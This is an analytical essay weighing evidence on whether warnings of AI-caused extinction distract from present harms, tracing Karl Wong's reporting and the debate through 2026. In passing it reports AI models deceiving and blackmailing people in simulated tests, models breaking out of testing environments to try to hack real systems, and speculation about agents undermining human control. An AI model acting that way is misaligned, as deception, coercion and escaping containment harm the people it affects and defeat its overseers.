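At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence that talk of extinction had crowded out present harms, but he gave it less weight than the executive order because an international meeting has good reason to discuss dangers that are necessarily global. The organisers had given the same explanation, saying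 that existing international processes and national governments could best deal with bias and misinformation.

His second source was Google search data from January 2022 onwards. Searches for prominent critics and AI ethics organisations were at least as common after the warnings of spring 2023 as before. He then tried to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, after allowing for the general excitement about AI. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. He considered both effects relatively weak, and could not distinguish most of the other effects from zero.

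These estimates depend on the model's assumption that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. Grunewald said this assumption was inaccurate. For instance, the Senate hearing in May could have led people to search for both extinction and discrimination. Many of the copyright searches also had nothing to do with AI, because the subject is so broad. Even so, copyright is one of the harms Wong lists, and it is the only case in which the model's estimate fits his argument.

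Grunewald's third measure was how many Twitter followers critics of AI had gained. They seem to have gained followers faster during the spring, and Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all saw sudden jumps around the time of the warnings or just after. Two of the critics Wong quotes gained an audience this way, which is a little awkward for the distraction argument. But some of the new followers may have come for the quarrel about extinction, and they were not necessarily paying attention to problems like biased medical software.

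The fourth was funding. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants in 2023 to organisations working on present harms, including the Algorithmic Justice League. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work, without saying over what period. Grunewald warned that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up yet. He thought the figures ruled out only the worst and most immediate effects.

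Finally, he compared the dispute to environmentalism, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, though polluted air contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Exposure to the worst outdoor air has fallen in rich countries over the past decade, but he noted that this could have happened even if climate change were a distraction.

Grunewald called each strand of his evidence weak and the evidence as a whole suggestive. Swoboda and colleagues, who rely heavily on his work, write that he shows current harms are "not being ignored in policy and public discourse". That is accurate, but Wong's claim would be true even if present harms had only received less attention than they otherwise would have. Grunewald's data also end about seven months after the extinction statement, so they can't show slower changes in what governments fund or whom they hire.

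### Experiments on readers

An experiment can separate cause from coincidence better than search data can. For a four-week course project, Friedrich surveyed 82 students, asking some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first (*Are AI Safety and AI Ethics Memetic Rivals?*, 2023). He then compared how significant the two groups thought each problem was and how much they supported policy and research funding to address it.

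Students who cared more about AI safety also tended to care more about bias, with a correlation of 0.28. Thinking about safety first did not lower concern about bias on any of the three measures, and it raised support for policy against bias by a standardised 0.23. Thinking about bias first had no significant effect on concern about safety. Friedrich concludes that the two causes are allies in public communication. But a sample of 82 is too small to detect a modest fall in concern, and a single significant result across three measures and two directions could be due to chance.

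*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject, which was either AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, the researchers used real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times.

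On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The equivalent rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

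One result favoured the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study found a small, insignificant rise instead. Hoes and Gilardi have good reason to trust the third study more, because it was larger and its participants rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one of each kind. Still, their title is firmer than their summary of the results, in which they report no consistent evidence of distraction.

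Their experiments are the best evidence against Wong on this point, at least if his claim is about what the public worries about. They are less informative about news coverage. An editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about hiring software, which readers then never see. The comparison with the control group doesn't capture this loss, because that group saw no headlines at all. The participants had also lived through a year of extinction coverage before the first study began, so five more headlines may not have changed much.

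### Agendas, money and expertise

Survey respondents can rate both extinction and present harms as serious risks, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and has to choose what to examine. Public concern also does not automatically put a problem on the agenda. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, notes that most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low compared with other public concerns. People could therefore worry about biased software as much as before while ministers spend their time on something else.

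Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that talk of extinction crowded out present harms. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms and risks of large AI models and sorted the problems into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. They say that the British summit and the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on AI governance, gave priority to speculative catastrophes instead. They call this difference between the research and the policy talks a "visibility gap".

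Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, one of the AI ethics organisations whose search traffic Grunewald had tracked, so they had a professional stake in the matter, as he did. A larger problem is that they measured only one side of the gap, because they searched the academic literature but did not survey the summit's agenda or the G7's documents in the same way. Grunewald's count of the roundtables supports them, at least on the summit. Even a careful measurement of the gap would not prove that the extinction warnings had caused it, since governments might have neglected discrimination anyway.

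Not every British institution followed the summit's lead. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Lawmakers had evidently heard the distraction argument by then, and some agreed with it.

Sometimes the conflict is over what a rule should say rather than the time it takes to write one, and more overall attention to AI does not settle it. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models and training data. Such limits make sense to someone who fears a system beyond human control, but they could interfere with rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. A commenter on Friedrich's post pointed out that many analysts of existential risk had wanted only a few companies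 to develop advanced AI so as to slow the race between them, which would concentrate power in those companies.

People can support other rules out of concern for either safety or fairness, such as the transparent algorithms and accountability for digital firms that Friedrich lists. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers in AI, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues believe something similar, but they use it as a reason to say less about extinction.

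The complaint continued after the experiments. In September 2025, Müller and Spielkamp objected in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that extreme optimists and pessimists were driving too many debates about AI. They wrote for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, and said they also took long-term risks seriously.

Grunewald came to think that the argument over distraction was not worth having. He wrote that people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about, and that people who disagreed might never agree on what counts as a distraction. Häggström also suggests that whether existential risk is real may matter more than whether it crowds out other concerns. If Whittaker is right that it is a ghost story, even an hour of a senator's time is wasted on it, but if Bengio is right, some loss of attention to other problems may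 be justified. The asteroid comparison in Noema likewise persuades only readers who already think that extinction by AI is about as unlikely as a large asteroid strike.

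## Wong's later reporting and the argument's return, 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Wong thought AI was unlikely to cause human extinction. Three years later, in *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*, Wong (2026) wrote in The Atlantic that it was "past time to start worrying". He had gradually changed his mind about the technology but kept most of his suspicions about the companies.

### Wong's articles after 2023

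In August 2025, Wong returned to the risk advocates in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. He wrote that their forecasts of catastrophe had become harder to dismiss because chatbots already seemed to be driving people into psychotic episodes and instructing them in self-mutilation. He also described simulated tests in which ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, deceived and blackmailed people. But he still doubted the pace of progress. OpenAI's new GPT-5 could not reliably count the letter b in "blueberry", and he thought the latest breakthrough might already be reaching its limits.

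In the 2025 article, Raji, who had made the distraction argument in 2023, still thought that self-improving, conscious machines had little to do with how AI systems work. She said that a model in a hospital or school was dangerous because of its shortcomings, but added that those shortcomings could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow". Wong wrote that the gap between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones might be shrinking, and that groups devoted to preventing an apocalypse had begun working on automation, privacy and deepfakes. Raji had accepted that a fault in a weak system may become worse in a strong one, which is enough for the two camps to work together on some things, though she was still not persuaded of extinction risk.

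Wong still believed that the executives' alarm had served their interests. He wrote that it had "always made for perversely excellent marketing", and for good lobbying too. He thought they had since replaced it with warnings about Chinese AI, which encouraged haste. He took the risk advocates seriously mainly because a tiny number of people were shaping a powerful technology with little public oversight, a concern that did not depend on the advocates' forecasts. He had made much the same complaint in 2023, when executives were telling the government how to regulate them.

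Wong's *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (2026), published in January, described a company that warned loudly about the dangers of AI but could not quite bring itself to slow down. Bender had asked in 2023 why people who gave such warnings were still building AI. Wong had suggested an answer in 2025, when he wrote that competition was pressing AI companies to rush ahead.

By April, Wong was focusing more on AI companies' power than on their motives. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. In *Claude Mythos Is Everyone’s Problem*, Wong (2026) warned that AI companies could already, or would soon be able to, launch major cyberattacks and cause huge swings in financial and labour markets. He added that in theory "nothing governs these companies other than their own morals and their investors". That was a slight exaggeration,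 since California had passed SB 53 the previous autumn. He may also have overstated investors' influence, because the share structure that Anthropic filed in October gives public shareholders almost no control (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*).

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI models had broken out of controlled testing environments and tried to hack real systems, according to *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), in which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, summarises a Washington Post report. In his August article, Wong treated these incidents as a reason to worry about both the technology and the companies' recklessness. He conceded that it was speculation to think groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could undermine human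 control, but called the idea far more grounded than it had been six months earlier.

His choice of sources had also changed. In 2023 he gave most of the space to five critics of the extinction statement, none of whom he quoted in August 2026. His outside sources, whom he called independent experts, did not work for OpenAI, but one came from the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, and another from the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 pause letter.

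Even so, Wong still looked for commercial motives. He pointed out that the incidents advertised how capable the products were, and that the idea of a boundlessly self-improving technology might appeal to investors when OpenAI sold shares to the public. He called the industry's doomsday prophecies "both sincere and cynical". He also disclosed that OpenAI has a content-licensing agreement with The Atlantic, but the article shows no obvious favour to the company.

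### Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, as Philbrick (2026) wrote in Slate's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Within a week, Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for AI development to slow down.

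Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and attracted much less notice. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million and a resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, and that request also drew far less attention. This time Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

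Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that the public was already angry about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opposition to them had become a majority view in February and March 2026, and that anger may have made people more receptive to a warning about extinction. The other is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon is right.

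### Lennard and Futrelle

On 14 September two left-wing American publications ran opposite responses. In The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) revived the distraction argument. Lennard asked whether the executives were only trying to attract investment, but declined to pursue the question. Whatever they believe, she argued, talk of existential risk is a very convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm AI is known to do. She therefore doesn't need to show that Altman is insincere, which is the hardest part of the 2023 argument to prove.

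But Lennard does not quite keep to it. She calls it "a suspicious time" for such warnings because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines, which implies suspicion of the motive too. Lichtenberg's account explains the same timing without assuming that the executives planned it. The executives also spoke up only after a junior researcher had attacked two of their companies.

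Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (The Nation, 2026) treated the dangers as real. It relied mostly on the summer's incidents and on researchers who had investigated them or resigned, and its subheading told readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". An earlier article in The Nation had called talk of existential threats a marketing strategy, citing Altman's threat to leave Europe as evidence. Neither Lennard nor Futrelle trusts the companies, but they disagree over whether fear of a catastrophe helps to restrain them or lets them avoid responsibility.

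### Ball and Newport

The science writer Philip Ball blamed the press's coverage of the story in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect that October. He argues that the industry has set the terms of debate for years by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best what it will do. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the interviewer could only express astonishment.

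Ball's complaint about deference is fair. He is less convincing when he blames the industry for the story itself, since he also mentions earlier warnings by people who weren't selling chatbots: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' publicity "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their own warnings, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they do not, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

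This restates Bender's question as a dilemma but leaves out the companies' answer, which is that stopping alone would leave the technology to somebody worse. The comparison with Ford does not refute that answer, because a Ford customer is safe from the fires once Ford stops selling the truck, but closing Anthropic would not protect anyone from a rival's uncontrollable AI.

But a company that gives this answer should be pressing hard for rules that bind its rivals too. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei on this point. He wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later, but he also argued that binding rules might be necessary in less than a year. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law. In a post after Anthropic announced Mythos, Amodei conceded that the measures his company had supported were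 "not enough", and said they had seemed like all that was possible.

After Coxon's resignation, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that people connected to the companies had gradually convinced him that their commitment to futurist ideas was sincere. He blames that commitment for the reckless experiments behind the summer's hacking, arguing that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do. He still believes that neither company can build a superintelligent machine.

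In Newport's version, belief in superintelligence causes present harms instead of distracting people from them. This improves on the decoy argument because it doesn't assume that companies are cynical, and it explains why a company might both frighten the public and behave carelessly. It also doesn't depend on Newport's confidence that superintelligence is far off, since careless experiments would be worse if superintelligence were close.

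Suspicion of the warnings can also serve AI enthusiasts. Messer (2026) promised Fortune readers "the most magical age in human history" in *The death of humanity* and told them that everyone promoting the story of doom had something to sell them. Wong had used a similar suspicion in 2023 to argue for stricter regulation.

### The pace of progress

Wong's 2023 claim that AI was improving only incrementally is now out of date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of exactly how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow with their size, a question that had been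 open for decades. Andreas Maier describes it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

In his August 2026 article, Wong dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI announced a "reasoning model" trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Companies train such models by reinforcement learning, giving them harder and harder problems and rewarding them for solutions. Whittaker's 2023 explanation, that the systems improved because they had more data and parameters, does not cover this kind of training.

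Wong was not alone in underestimating AI. The Atlantic's *AI Has Broken Containment* describes talk of progress slowing or even stopping for most of 2024 and 2025. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman had believed the critics who called AI a con, and thought young researchers who worked on rogue AI were wasting their talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he now asks readers to trust the group that has predicted better. That is good advice about the pace of progress, but nobody can have a record of predicting human extinction. People who correctly predicted AI's abilities may still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

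### Costly acts and share offerings

The executives gave up almost nothing by issuing their warnings in 2023. In the autumn of 2026, however, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A company that wanted only to look careful could have done so without giving up a release. Still, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and a company has a commercial reason to withhold a model that deceives its users, whether or not it worries about extinction.

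Permanently withholding the best models would be a much greater sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models can be released safely. The report describes a debate among staff, and neither company has stopped selling its models as a result.

The warnings may also have reduced buyers' goodwill toward the companies. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down unsettled some startups that buy from them. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell in the days around the slowdown calls. Both facts count against the view that fear reliably sells AI. Much larger falls followed in November, but they are weak evidence about the effect of extinction warnings, because investors were then worried about financing, returns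 on AI spending and data centre construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*.

A government may also act on the danger. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #173* that in June the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's two newest models. The administration said that someone had found a way round one model's safeguards, and complained that Amodei did not take the problem seriously enough. He had tried to explain why he saw no need for a shutdown. His years of warnings may have made officials more willing to act, though that is a guess. Still, a company that describes its products as dangerous has little reason to be surprised when a government agrees. As in Altman's dispute over the European AI Act, an executive who had asked for government action objected to the action he got.

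Despite these costs, both companies had more reason than usual to impress investors. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Wong had written in August that OpenAI was likely to follow soon. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noticed that Anthropic's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. If the company's warnings were mainly meant to attract investors, one would expect it to give investors the same message as everyone else.

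In a January essay summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei had argued instead that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that this would tempt the industry's leaders to play down the risks and hide signs of trouble. He is not a neutral witness, but his argument is compatible with Wong's. A company may attract investors by saying its technology is powerful enough to end the world, but it probably won't attract them by admitting that a recent model lied to its testers.

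### Data centres, polls and European law

Present harms were campaign issues in the autumn of 2026, which is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds them out. Eight weeks after Coxon's post, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Candidates in the midterm elections also campaigned on job losses and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

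In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent of Americans were also somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. Like the participants in the 2024 survey experiments, voters could hold both worries at once.

That does not entirely answer Wong, who was thinking mainly of harms to marginalised people. Public concern about present harms clearly grew, but much of the increase was about harms that the majority could feel, such as the cost of electricity.

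European law is similarly uneven. An amendment to the AI Act banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026. It also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Wong's 2023 list of harms included non-consensual pornography, which the ban addresses, and recruiting software, whose makers now have longer to comply.

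The delay is a loss for people worried about discrimination, but talk of extinction does not explain it well. The amendment took effect in July, before Coxon resigned, and was part of a drive to simplify the EU's digital rules. Complaints about red tape are a likelier cause. Birhane and colleagues found them among the industry's most common arguments.
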